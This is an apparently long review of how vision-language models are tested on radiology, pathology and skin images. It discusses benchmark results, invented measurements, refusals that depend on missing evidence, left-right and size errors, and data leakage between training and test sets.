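The two MedGemma models did equally well on ordinary questions, but the larger one was far better at detecting a false premise. An ordinary accuracy score would not have shown this difference, which matters whenever a clinician's question contains a mistake. All ten models did poorly against open suggestions, with an average score of 15.8%. Nine are open models, and the tenth, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, so the results may not apply to current leading models.

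Cao and Peng report no statistically significant differences among the top four models, but their test compares average ranks over 20 combinations of question type and image type, which is a weak way to detect differences. On the 1,000 questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 72.9% and MedGemma-27B scored 57.1%, a much larger gap than sampling error would normally produce.

A similar test should include matching questions with true premises, because otherwise a model that objects to every question would get a perfect score.

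### Invented measurements

Measurements are a particular risk because a precise number looks as if the model measured it. A simple test is to ask for the size of a nodule in millimetres from a picture with no scale. Nobody can work that out from the picture, so any specific answer is invented.

*MedBench v5* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models on cases that unfold over several turns. The researchers removed evidence, delayed it or added a contradiction, and a judge model checked each reply for claims the case didn't support. Invented numbers included test results, measurements and drug doses. The table compares the original cases with a version in which some evidence was missing and some came late.

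| Model | Share of numbers invented, original → altered | Invented claims repeated later, original → altered | Key evidence omitted, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% → 20% | 11% → 35% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8% → 14% | 11% → 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 8% | 5% → 33% | 32% |

Missing and delayed evidence made all three models more likely to repeat an invented claim in a later turn. If a clinician asks follow-up questions, a made-up measurement in the first reply can become the basis for later advice. GPT-5.5 invented the fewest numbers in the original cases but left out more key evidence than the other two, so a test that counted only inventions would have missed its main weakness.

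Each condition had only 15 multimodal cases, so small differences between models mean little. The judge may also have marked some correct observations as invented because they were visible in the image but missing from the case notes. Ding and colleagues checked automatic scoring on other tasks in the benchmark and found only fair agreement with human raters (weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.32).

### When a refusal helps

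A model's refusal to answer is useful only if it depends on the evidence. Khoramfar and colleagues tested this by removing every MRI slice that showed the tumour or the swelling around it. A neuroradiologist who examined 30 of the shortened scans chose "UNSURE" for all of them. The table shows how often the models chose "UNSURE" on contrast-enhanced scans.

| Model | "UNSURE" on the full scan | "UNSURE" without the tumour slices |
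|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3.3% | 68.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 41.1% |
| MedGemma-27B | 2.3% | 23.9% |

When the slices showing the tumour were removed from the scans, GPT-5.4 usually declined to give a diagnosis, as it should have, but it still named a type of tumour for more than a quarter of the patients. Explicit instructions to answer "UNSURE" when the evidence was insufficient raised the rate at which it declined from 73.3% to 80.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on the full scans (80.0%), but it still gave a diagnosis for most patients when the tumour slices were removed.

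Small open models can be much worse at this. In *Dr. No* (2026), the unmodified LLaVA 1.6 7B rarely declined to answer unanswerable questions about images. Giving a model the option to decline doesn't guarantee that it will decline the questions it would get wrong. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which used medical questions without images, Qwen3-14B scored 47.8% without the option. With it, the model declined 22.2% of the questions and scored 37.2%. If that score counts declined questions as wrong, the model was right on 47.9% of the questions it answered, about what it would have achieved by declining at random.

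A refusal is also more useful when it helps the person decide what to do next. A patient with a photograph of a mole can act on "I can't judge this from a photo; please see a doctor", but a reply that only declines to discuss medical images may leave the patient with no advice. Similarly, an empty draft report wastes a radiologist's time, but a draft noting that the model couldn't assess part of the lung shows the radiologist where to look.

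The hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs specified that an X-ray stays in the normal queue when the model refuses to answer, so a refusal can amount to a missed case. In the hypothetical test, the model found 120 of 140 collapsed lungs. If it refused to answer on 8 of the other 20, and the hospital left those refusals out of the calculation, sensitivity would be 120/132, or 91%, but the model would still have flagged only 86% of the patients with collapsed lungs.

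The hospital could instead move every refused X-ray to the front of the queue. That would bring forward the 8 missed patients and reduce the harm by 8 × 20 = 160. If the model also refused on 2% of the 6,860 X-rays without a collapsed lung, the change would add 137 false flags and still be slightly worthwhile. At 3%, it would add 206 false flags and do more harm than good.

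## Testing on radiology images

In August 2025, the best general model scored 30% on a set of difficult radiology cases where radiologists scored 83%. On a larger set from the same makers in 2026, the most accurate model came close to the radiologists. Both tests require one diagnosis per case, but reading a scan involves much more.

### What a single picture leaves out

A chest CT scan is a stack of several hundred slices, and a radiologist scrolls through all of them. General models usually receive only a sample of the slices. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing radiology reports, lists Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 among the models that work this way. For example, if a scan has 300 slices, each 1 mm thick, a 6 mm nodule appears on six of them. A model given five evenly spaced slices sees one in every 60, so the chance that one of them shows the nodule is 6 in 60, or 10%. In the other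 90% of cases, a model that correctly finds no nodule in its five slices will still miss the one in the scan.

Other models take the whole scan as input, but small details can still disappear when the software shrinks the scan or merges neighbouring features to save computation. *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), which presents a model that avoids further merging, adds that converting a scan into a sequence for a language model doesn't automatically preserve each feature's location.

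Radiologists also adjust the contrast of a CT scan by choosing which range of densities, or window, to display. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, where air is −1,000 and water is 0, and a screen can't show the whole range clearly at once. A typical soft-tissue window shows −160 to 240, so a faint lung nodule at −600 looks as black as the air around it. A typical lung window shows −1,350 to 150, which reveals the nodule but makes a liver tumour hard to see. If the tumour is 20 units less dense than the liver, the difference takes up 5% of the brightness range in the soft-tissue window and 1.3% in the lung window. Saving each slice as an ordinary picture fixes the window, so evaluators should record which one they used.

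A radiologist also knows why the doctor ordered the scan, compares it with earlier ones, and has to report important findings that nobody asked about. Most test questions name the finding to look for. To test whether a model reports unexpected findings, an evaluator can give it only the doctor's request, such as "kidney stone?", and include scans that also show something unrelated, such as a nodule at the base of the lung.

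### Radiology's Last Exam

For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gathered 50 difficult cases from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Each case is a single CT, MRI or X-ray image without a patient history. Two radiologists selected only cases where the image alone established one diagnosis. Readers name the diagnosis without a list of options. An exact answer earns one point and a partly correct one half a point. The team keeps the cases private.

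*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports a November 2025 test of a newer model on the same cases.

| Reader | Tested or reported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, high-thinking mode, average of three runs | November 2025 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
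| Four trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 12 August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 August 2025 | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 4 August 2025 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 6 August 2025 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 August 2025 | 1% |

The claim that Gemini 3.0 Pro overtook the trainees is weaker than it looks. The original paper also reports that the trainees' accuracy was 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. These figures can't average 45%. Weighted by the number of cases, they average 56%, and the paper's breakdown by body system gives 55%. If the breakdowns are right, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored slightly below the trainees in its web version and about the same as them in high-thinking mode. Its three runs also ranged from 52% to 60%. The improvement over GPT-5 and the gap to the radiologists are both much larger than these uncertainties.

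The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes the results of RadLE 2.0, the 2026 version, which compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists on 200 cases. Readers rate their confidence from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know", which scores zero. At full confidence, a correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

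These scores depend on how confidently a model answers as well as how often it is right. A model that gets 120 cases right and 80 wrong, always with full confidence, scores 400. If it answered "I don't know" on 60 of those 80, it would score 1,000. This is why the ranking by score differs from the ranking by accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, nearly level with the radiologists, but Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. Both models now have newer versions, which may do better.

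Ordinary exam questions are a weaker test of image reading because a model can answer many of them from the text alone. On Japan's radiology board exam, OpenAI's o3 scored 72% with the images and 67% without them, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. RadLE avoids this problem by giving no text about the patient, but the radiologists who take it then also lack information they would normally have.

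### A missed appendicitis

One RadLE case shows acute appendicitis. The appendix is swollen and filled with fluid, and the fat around it looks streaky, a sign of inflammation. Datta and colleagues describe how GPT-5 reached the wrong answer:

1. It failed to identify the appendix reliably.
2. It considered two kinds of intussusception, in which one piece of bowel slides into the next.
3. It switched to Crohn disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel.
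4. It returned to its earlier idea and answered "small bowel intussusception".

This answer earns no credit on RadLE, but an easier question could have hidden the failure. GPT-5 raised the possibility of inflammation at one point, so it might have correctly answered "yes" if asked whether the bowel area looked inflamed. The error could be dangerous for the patient, because an inflamed appendix can burst if left untreated.

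Gemini 3.0 Pro located the appendix, described the swelling and the streaky fat, ruled out five similar conditions and gave the right diagnosis. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these accounts are better evidence of GPT-5's errors than of their causes.

### Cases with several images

MedThinkVQA, a benchmark by Yao and colleagues, is closer to ordinary practice. Its 720 test cases come from Eurorad, a peer-reviewed collection of radiology teaching cases, and average 8.1 images each. Most combine different kinds of scan, and 30.4% include follow-up scans. The model reads a short patient history and chooses from five diagnoses, so random guessing would score 20%.

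| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial, general | 57.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Commercial, general | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Commercial, general | 54.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open, general | 52.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open, general | 50.6% |
| Lingshu-32B | Open, medical | 43.2% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | Open, general | 40.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Open, general | 32.9% |
| MedGemma-27B | Open, medical | 31.8% |

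The margin of error for the highest scores is about ±3.6 points, too wide to rank the top three models. Yao and colleagues say these scores are far below clinicians' performance on a subset of cases. But the comparison somewhat disadvantages the models, because the team removed cases that text-only models could solve and, when a case had too many wrong options, preferred to keep those that had misled OpenAI's o4-mini.

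The test is too easy in one respect, because someone has already picked out the useful images for each teaching case. An expert audit found that 88% of the images supported the final diagnosis. In a full CT scan, most slices may show nothing relevant, and finding the few that do is part of the radiologist's work.

The models' main difficulty seems to be reading the images. When Yao and colleagues added the radiologist's written summary of the findings, GPT-5's accuracy rose from about 46% to 88%, and MedGemma-27B's from about 35% to 76%. When the models wrote their own summaries first, they did worse than with no summary. The gain from the radiologists' summaries probably overestimates what better image reading could achieve, because people who publish a teaching case know the diagnosis and may emphasise the findings that point to it.

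### Large chest X-ray and CT question sets

The largest question sets are not the hardest. ReXVQA has about 696,000 questions with answers and GEMeX has 1.6 million, according to *CheXpercept* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). But Asadi and colleagues found that a small text-only model beat the leading vision-language models on ReXVQA.

CheXpercept has 10,400 questions on 2,100 chest X-rays. The first step is to determine whether a named abnormality is present. The model then receives an outline of the abnormality and must decide whether it needs major correction and, if so, choose where to expand or shrink it. The last questions concern the abnormality's location, spread and severity, and which side is worse. Six medical experts reviewed the material. Choi and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and most did adequately on the first step but much worse on the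 later ones.

Part of that fall comes from the strictest scoring method, in which one mistake fails every later step. A model that is right 80% of the time at each of four steps would complete all four only 41% of the time. The team therefore also scores each step after correcting the model's earlier mistakes, which better shows where it has trouble. The severity questions have a different weakness. They grade an abnormality only by how much of the lungs it covers, with cut-offs at one-third and two-thirds, although a small abnormality can be more dangerous than a large one.

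In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, both radiologists were more accurate than every AI system on a balanced set of chest X-ray questions. The balance matters because a system that always answers "yes" could have beaten the radiologists if every X-ray had shown the finding.

*DeepTumorVQA* (2026) reports that some models beat radiologists at answering questions about abdominal CT scans. Two radiologists answered 200 questions with the full scan and adjustable contrast, and the more experienced one scored about 54%. A model trained for the task scored 66.3% from only five slices of the scan, and one given the whole scan scored 59.8%. Models without this training scored about 38% from five slices.

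This doesn't show that the trained models were better at radiology. Of the 200 questions, 45 asked for measurements, such as an organ's volume, which radiologists don't normally estimate by eye. *CT-Navigator* (2026) criticises the benchmark for including measurements that reports don't routinely contain. Experience made almost no difference on these questions. The senior radiologist scored 2.2 points higher than the junior one, compared with 23.3 points higher on recognising abnormalities. The models had also been trained on this kind of question, and the radiologists' scores have a margin of error of about ±7 points.

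### Errors of size, side and location

One wrong diagnosis can contain several errors. In one RadLE case, Datta and colleagues showed GPT-5 an X-ray of a urinary tract with a ureterocele, a balloon-like swelling where the tube from the kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed the swelling, described cysts in two normal kidneys and diagnosed polycystic kidney disease, an inherited condition. This is scored as one wrong answer, so an evaluator who wants to know what went wrong has to mark the missed swelling and the nonexistent cysts separately.

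Small findings are easy to miss, and an average can hide how often a model misses them. If 80% of the tumours in a test are large, a model that finds 95% of the large ones and 40% of the small ones has an overall sensitivity of 84%. Evaluators should therefore report sensitivity by size.

An evaluator can test whether a model locates a structure correctly by asking it to draw a box around that structure. For *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 418 requests from SLAKE's images, such as "Locate the liver". Intersection over union measures how closely the model's box matches the reference box, and a perfect match scores 1.

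| Model | Boxes scoring at least 0.5 | Average intersection over union |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17.9% | 0.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.9% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.6% | 0.11 |
| Same box in the centre every time | 2.6% | 0.10 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.6% | 0.07 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.0% | 0.05 |

The models often drew boxes far too large for small targets, and all of them failed on a small lung cancer. A model can also score low for a technical reason. If it gives coordinates on a different scale from the one requested, its boxes will appear in the wrong place even if it has found the target. Asking for a box around something obvious, such as a printed letter on the X-ray, would reveal this error.

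Some models also confused left and right on chest X-rays, where the patient's right lung normally appears on the viewer's left. A test that accepts "pneumonia" as a full answer misses this error. A test of whether models identify the correct side needs equal numbers of left-sided and right-sided findings, so that a model gains nothing by always choosing the same side. When a model marks abnormalities with boxes, the evaluator can reflect each incorrect box across the midline of the chest. If the reflected box matches the abnormality's location, the model probably found the abnormality but got the side wrong.

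Monon, Rahman and colleagues (2026) wrote 9,077 questions about 1,601 CT scans for *Lost in Volume*, covering sides, locations and the relative positions of structures. *Your other Left!* (2025) found that vision-language models fail at judging relative positions in medical images. Small errors in location can also matter. In one RadLE case, GPT-5 identified a cyst in the middle of the chest but failed to place it inside the heart.

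A model can also give the right diagnosis while describing the image wrongly, and a score based only on the diagnosis counts this as a success. GPT-5.5 answered 80.1% of SLAKE's closed questions correctly, although fewer than a fifth of the boxes it drew were good matches. The questions and box requests were different, so this doesn't prove that any particular correct answer relied on the wrong part of the image. Checking the descriptions directly gives better evidence. Two experts who reviewed 202 reasoning steps from 50 MedThinkVQA cases found errors in 44 of them, 34 of which involved misreading an image.

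Showing the model only the relevant area is not a good remedy. When Chen, Shi and colleagues cropped images to the correct box, GPT-5.5's accuracy on closed questions about anatomy fell from 84.8% to 66.8%. The crop probably removed the surroundings that show which organ or side of the body is in the image.

### Medical open models

The strongest results so far come from commercial general models, and they are weak evidence of how well the medical models that a hospital can download and run itself perform. On MedThinkVQA, Lingshu-32B and MedGemma-27B scored well below Qwen3.5-27B, an open general model of similar size. Choi and colleagues found almost no advantage for medical models on CheXpercept. On RadLE 2.0, open and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence, according to The Decoder.

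Training on a specific task can help a small model considerably, as it did on DeepTumorVQA, but it can also remove an ability that nobody tested. Chen, Shi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions and answers from VQA-RAD and SLAKE. Its accuracy on SLAKE's closed questions rose from 64.6% to 77.1%, but it no longer produced any usable bounding boxes in 418 attempts. When the training also included some correct boxes, the model kept the higher accuracy and located organs better than any of the untrained models. A hospital that adapts an open model should then repeat its location tests.

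### Different hospitals, machines and patients

There is much less evidence on how accuracy varies between hospitals, scanners and patient groups. RadLE breaks down its results only by image type and body system, and describes even those groups as too small for firm conclusions.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that several models confidently denied that a collapsed lung was present on X-rays labelled as showing one, and did so more firmly than for any other finding. This bears directly on the hospital that wants to flag collapsed lungs. In the first collection of X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, and the labels came from written reports. The study therefore repeated the test on a second collection, in which radiologists had outlined the collapsed lung, and the main result was the same.

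On 432 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 432 without, MedGemma found only 38% of the collapsed lungs, although its average confidence was 99.2%. Its overall accuracy was 66.3%, which implies that it was right on about 95% of the X-rays without a collapsed lung. Lingshu did better, with 76.7% accuracy and 84.1% confidence, so not all medical models fail this badly.

The type of X-ray machine may also affect the results. Lotfinia and colleagues found that covering the relevant region changed fewer correct answers on X-rays taken from front to back, which mostly come from portable machines. The difference was statistically significant for only one model, and the two groups of X-rays had different mixes of findings, so the machine may not be the cause.

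A hospital can use its own test to compare the model's performance across machines or patient groups, but it needs many cases in each group. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 80%, it needs about 200 diseased cases per group. The hospital planned for only 140 collapsed lungs in total. If half of them came from portable machines and the model detected about 86% overall, the margin of error for the difference between machines would be about ±12 points.

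## Testing on pathology images

When pathologists chose which parts of a slide to show, the best vision-language model in a 2026 comparison was about as accurate as third-year residents. There is much less evidence on whole slides, where the model has to find the important parts itself.

### What a chosen patch removes

A digitised slide is too large for a model to take in at full detail. A piece of tissue 20 mm by 15 mm, scanned at a quarter of a micrometre per pixel, produces an image of 80,000 by 60,000 pixels, or 4.8 billion in total. Most question sets instead use one small patch, often 224 pixels wide. At 20× magnification, that patch is about 0.11 mm across, and covering the tissue would take about 24,000 of them.

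Whoever picks the patch has already done much of the pathologist's work. A small deposit of cancer in a lymph node may lie in only a few of the slide's patches, and finding it is the hard part. The patch also fixes the magnification, whereas a pathologist moves between low power, which shows how the tissue is arranged and whether a growth invades its surroundings, and high power, which shows the nuclei. A single patch can't show how far a tumour extends or whether it reaches the edge where the surgeon cut.

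*CPathAgent* (2025) points out that most tests use either small patches or whole slides and skip the large regions in between. It introduces a benchmark for these regions, PathMMU-HR², which three pathologists checked.

### PathMMU and questions that give away the answer

PathMMU, from 2024, is the best-known patch benchmark after PathVQA. It has 33,573 questions, according to *PathCoT* (2025). *A Versatile Pathology Co-pilot via Reasoning Enhanced Multimodal Large Language Model* (2025) lists the image sources as journal articles, textbook atlases, teaching videos, social media posts and older labelled datasets. *Patho-R1* (2025) had to leave out some questions whose images came from deleted posts, so scores from different years may not be based on exactly the same questions.

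In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran PathMMU's small test set with and without the images. The pathologists' score comes from *PathReasoner-R1* (2026).

| Reader | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 51.3% |
| Pathologists | 71.8% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.8% | 45.7% |
| Patho-R1-7B | 63.1% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 30.5% |
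| Random guessing | 23.4% | 23.4% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 6 points higher than the pathologists, but it could get about half of its points above chance without the slides, so the result is weak evidence that it interprets tissue better than pathologists do.

Patho-R1-7B is a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with extra training on pathology. This training raised its score by 11.5 points with images and by 17.3 points without them, so the gap between the two scores fell from 21.1 points to 15.3. The gap can shrink even if the model reads images as well as before, because questions that it can answer with or without the image don't count towards the gap. But the 11.5-point gain doesn't show that the model reads images better.

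PathBind is a stricter test drawn from 13,139 questions in five pathology sets. Its developers removed faulty questions and those that several language models could answer from the text alone, which left 6,356. Pathologists then chose 1,500 of these.

### Several fields from one case

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the way residents learn. Each case shows two to eight fields (views through the microscope), usually of one lesion, from low to high magnification. 436 cases came from a hospital's teaching library and 800 from published atlases. In the main task, the model chooses from ten diagnoses, including the disease's classic look-alikes where it has any.

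Eight pathologists and residents, two at each level, answered 120 of the teaching cases. They named a diagnosis before seeing the ten options.

| Reader | Ten options | No options |
|---|---|---|
| Attending (fully trained) pathologists | 86.3% | 77.5% |
| Third-year residents | 77.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8% | 42.5% |
| Second-year residents | 68.8% | 52.5% |
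| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.7% | 46.7% |
| First-year residents | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.3% | 27.5% |
| Patho-R1-7B | 37.5% | 36.7% |

When given a list of ten diagnoses to choose from, GPT-5.6 Sol nearly matched Claude Sonnet 5.5. Without the list, its score fell by 33 points, compared with 9 for the attendings. Pathologists don't get such a list in practice, so the second column is the better guide to clinical use. It may somewhat understate the models' performance, because the automatic grader was stricter than a pathologist who graded 297 of their answers.

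The sample is small, so Claude Sonnet 5.5's score has a margin of error of about ±7.5 points, and two readers can't represent all attendings. The study also left out Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which lead on MMBU.

Other results on the full teaching set are less reassuring. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was right 78.3% of the time on average, but it was right under all ten orderings of the answer options in only 61.7% of cases. For Qwen3.5-9B, the best open model, the figures were 50.6% and 17.9%. In a separate task, Claude Sonnet 5.5 classed 11.4% of malignant or pre-invasive cases as harmless, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 33.6%. The open model Qwen2-VL-7B made the same error on only 3.3%, but it called 89.9% of the harmless cases malignant or borderline.

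Zhang and colleagues also tested whether 28 open models used the extra fields. When the models were given only the highest-power field, the share of teaching cases they got right in every ordering changed by between −7.1 and +2.1 points. Deleting the one line that named the organ lowered that share by up to 9.4 points. On atlas cases with three or more fields, the two changes had about the same effect. The team didn't repeat this with the commercial models, so it's still unclear how well the strongest models combine magnifications.

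### Whole slides and models that navigate them

Buckley, Weihrauch and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Gigapixel Pathology Images with Large Multimodal Models*, built a system called GIANT that lets a general model explore a slide:

1. The program shows the model a small picture of the whole slide, with position marks along the edges, and the question.
2. The model explains what it sees and gives the coordinates of a region to enlarge.
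3. The program returns that region as a new image.
4. The model repeats this, and must answer by the twentieth step.

The MultiPathQA benchmark has 934 questions on 868 slides. Three of its five tasks are naming the cancer, naming the organ and grading prostate cancer. The fourth uses SlideBench questions, which a language model wrote from pathology reports. The fifth uses 128 questions that two pathologists wrote.

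*How Seemingly Inconsequential Design Choices Dictate Performance of LLMs in Pathology* (Weihrauch, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) then tested simpler ways of showing the same slides. The table combines results from both studies, and its first three columns give the average accuracy across categories.

| Method | Cancer type | Organ | Prostate grade | SlideBench | Pathologists' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
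| Random guessing | 3.3% | 5.0% | 16.7% | – | 25.0% |
| GPT-5, no image | 2.3% | 6.2% | 5.3% | 54.0% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5, 30 small patches, one at a time | 15.1% | 38.1% | 21.5% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| GPT-5, navigating with GIANT | 32.3% | 54.1% | 23.4% | 58.0% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5, best patch setting for each task | 43.9% | 71.6% | 31.0% | 61.9% | 63.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 20 large patches together | 63.0% | 75.5% | 27.6% | 60.9% | 64.8% |
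| SlideChat (pathology chat model) | 3.3% | 4.7% | 17.0% | 70.5% | 37.5% |
| TITAN (pathology foundation model) | 88.8% | 93.4% | 27.0% | 39.0% | 43.8% |

How an evaluator shows the slide to a model can affect the score more than the choice of model. Earlier studies usually gave general models 30 small patches, one at a time, and took a majority vote of the answers. Weihrauch and colleagues instead showed 20 patches together, each 896 pixels wide and at half the magnification, covering about 43 times as much tissue in total. GPT-5's score for cancer type rose from 15.1% to 39.5%. The scores in the "best patch setting" row are slightly inflated because the team chose each setting using the same questions it scored the models on.

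On a separate collection with 12 cancer types, using larger patches instead of small patches shown together raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 32.5% to 55.9%, but GPT-5's only from 32.7% to 36.5%. The advice to use larger patches is sound, but a laboratory should measure the gain for its own model.

GPT-5 identified more cancers from 20 random large patches than by navigating with GIANT. Yet a pathologist who compared GIANT's regions with random ones, without knowing which were which, preferred GIANT's in 24 cases and the random ones in 7, with 19 ties. The random patches probably did well because a large tumour looks much the same in many places, so almost any view of it is enough to identify it. MultiPathQA is therefore a weak test of a model's ability to find something small. On the 20 mm by 15 mm piece of tissue, 30 random small patches would have only about an 8% chance of landing on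 a tumour 1 mm wide.

A pathologist also reviewed 28 of GIANT's written explanations. The model often settled on a diagnosis early and reinterpreted later findings to fit it. It also called ordinary tissue edges "margins", the term for the surface where the surgeon cut. In a real report, that mistake could suggest that cancer remains in the patient.

### General models and pathology foundation models

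TITAN is a foundation model trained on pathology slides. It turns a slide into a set of numbers and matches them to a list of labels, but it can't hold a conversation. It is much better than the general models at naming a cancer type from a list. It is also better at naming organs, but its training included slides from the collection used for that test. The general models did much better than TITAN on the pathologists' questions, which GPT-5 had to rewrite as lists of labels for TITAN.

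Weihrauch and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the gap between general and specialised models. This is convincing for chat models such as SlideChat, which did no better than chance on three tasks. But their comparison leaves out TITAN, which still leads Gemini 3 Flash by 26 points on cancer type.

Combining the two kinds of model has had mixed results. When Buckley and colleagues let GIANT consult CONCH, another pathology model, its organ score rose from 54.1% to 63.7%, but its cancer-type score fell from 32.3% to 18.6%. The agent sometimes proposed wrong diagnoses and then used CONCH to confirm them.

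### Stains, scanners and familiar slides

Laboratories differ in their dyes, staining times and scanners, so their slides differ in colour and sharpness. A model can learn these differences instead of the signs of disease. If one hospital supplied most of the kidney cancers in a training set, the model can use the shade of pink in that hospital's slides as a clue to kidney cancer.

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks*, cite earlier work that identified the source hospital from the tissue image with an AUROC of up to 0.998. They also found that TITAN and CONCH preserve this hospital signature. On a scale where 1 means identical, TITAN's representations of slides from different hospitals had an average similarity of 0.23, compared with 0.74 for different patients from the same hospital and 0.90 for slides from the same patient.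 Some of the similarity within a hospital may come from disease, since a hospital may have supplied mainly one type of cancer.

Most public whole-slide question sets draw on one source, The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), so training and test sets share patients as well as hospitals. The audit found that the training part of WSI-Bench includes 92.3% of the patients in a SlideBench test and all of those in the WSI-VQA test. WSI-VQA's training and test parts share no patients, but every hospital in the test also appears in training. In an older experiment on image classifiers, cited by the audit, using tissue from the same patient in both training and test data inflated accuracy by up to 41 points. SlideChat's score of 70.5% on SlideBench is especially suspect because the same process produced its training questions and the test.

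Memorisation of textbook figures seems to have been less of a problem in CaseScope. On the 347 diagnoses that appear in both parts, the four commercial models did 13 points worse on the atlas cases, where having memorised published figures should have helped them. Zhang and colleagues also found no copies of their images among 228,899 public ones. Neither result is conclusive. The two parts differ in print quality and answer options, and the search would have missed cropped copies and covered only a fraction of the images commercial models may have been trained on.

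None of these experiments measured how often a change of stain or scanner alters a vision-language model's answer. A laboratory can measure the scanner's effect by scanning the same 200 slides on two machines and comparing the model's answers, with a repeat scan on one machine as the control.

### Grading and counting

Models grade selected fields of view better than whole slides. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the correct grade under every ordering of the answer options for 79.5% of CaseScope's 44 grading cases. Because there are so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that score is wide, from about 66% to 89%. No open model exceeded 36.4% on the same cases. On MultiPathQA's prostate slides, no method scored above 31%.

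Prostate grading depends on how much of the tumour each growth pattern covers, which may explain part of the difference. A tumour that is mostly pattern 3 with some of the more aggressive pattern 4 belongs to grade group 2. If pattern 4 covers more of the tumour than pattern 3, the tumour belongs to group 3, and the treatment may change. A patch containing both patterns doesn't show which one covers more of the whole tumour.

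Plain accuracy is also a crude score for grades, because an error of one grade counts the same as an error of four. Quadratic-weighted kappa weights errors by the square of their size, so a four-grade error counts 16 times as much as a one-grade error. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.81 on this measure, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.64.

Neither CaseScope nor MultiPathQA has a separate task for counting dividing cells, although treatment can depend on the count. In gastrointestinal stromal tumours, for example, more than five dividing cells in 5 mm², an area that would fill about 400 small patches, indicates a higher risk of recurrence. An evaluator should score such counts by whether they fall on the correct side of the threshold. Counting 4 cells when pathologists find 6 is a serious error because it changes the risk group, which counting 40 instead of 60 would not do.

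### Which clinical questions the tests can answer

| Question | Evidence from current tests |
|---|---|
| Which disease do these chosen fields show? | Good, with a small comparison against pathologists |
| Which common cancer is on this slide? | Fair, but mostly from one public collection |
| What grade is it? | Limited on chosen fields; poor results on whole prostate slides |
| Is there a tiny deposit in this lymph node? | Almost none |
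| Has the surgeon removed the whole tumour? | Almost none |
| Does the case need another stain or a genetic test? | Almost none; CaseScope shows only the standard stain |

A laboratory that wants to use a multimodal model to help check lymph nodes for cancer has to build its own test from whole slides, including many without cancer. It also has to report the model's results separately for small and large deposits.

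## Testing on skin and eye images

In tests from early 2026, chatbots judging biopsied skin lesions either missed many cancers or suspected cancer in many harmless growths. They were better at spotting diabetic damage in photographs of the retina, but their accuracy fell on a second set of photographs. The most recent models in the skin tests were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show how well Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra would do.

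### Phone photographs and dermoscopy

A phone photograph shows the surface of the skin in whatever light the patient has. A yellow lamp changes the colours, blur hides the edge of a mole, and without a ruler nobody can tell its size. A dermoscope's even, reflection-free light reveals patterns of pigment just below the surface, which dermatologists use to tell melanoma, the skin cancer that causes most deaths, from a harmless mole. But a close-up shows only one mole, and doctors also check whether a mole looks different from the patient's others.

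A model's score on one kind of image is a poor guide to its score on the other. *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in distinguishing melanoma from nevi* gives these results for two older models:

| Model | Photographs: sensitivity / specificity | Dermoscopy: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.6% / 79.4% | 96.5% / 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.6% / 90.6% | 56.4% / 98.8% |

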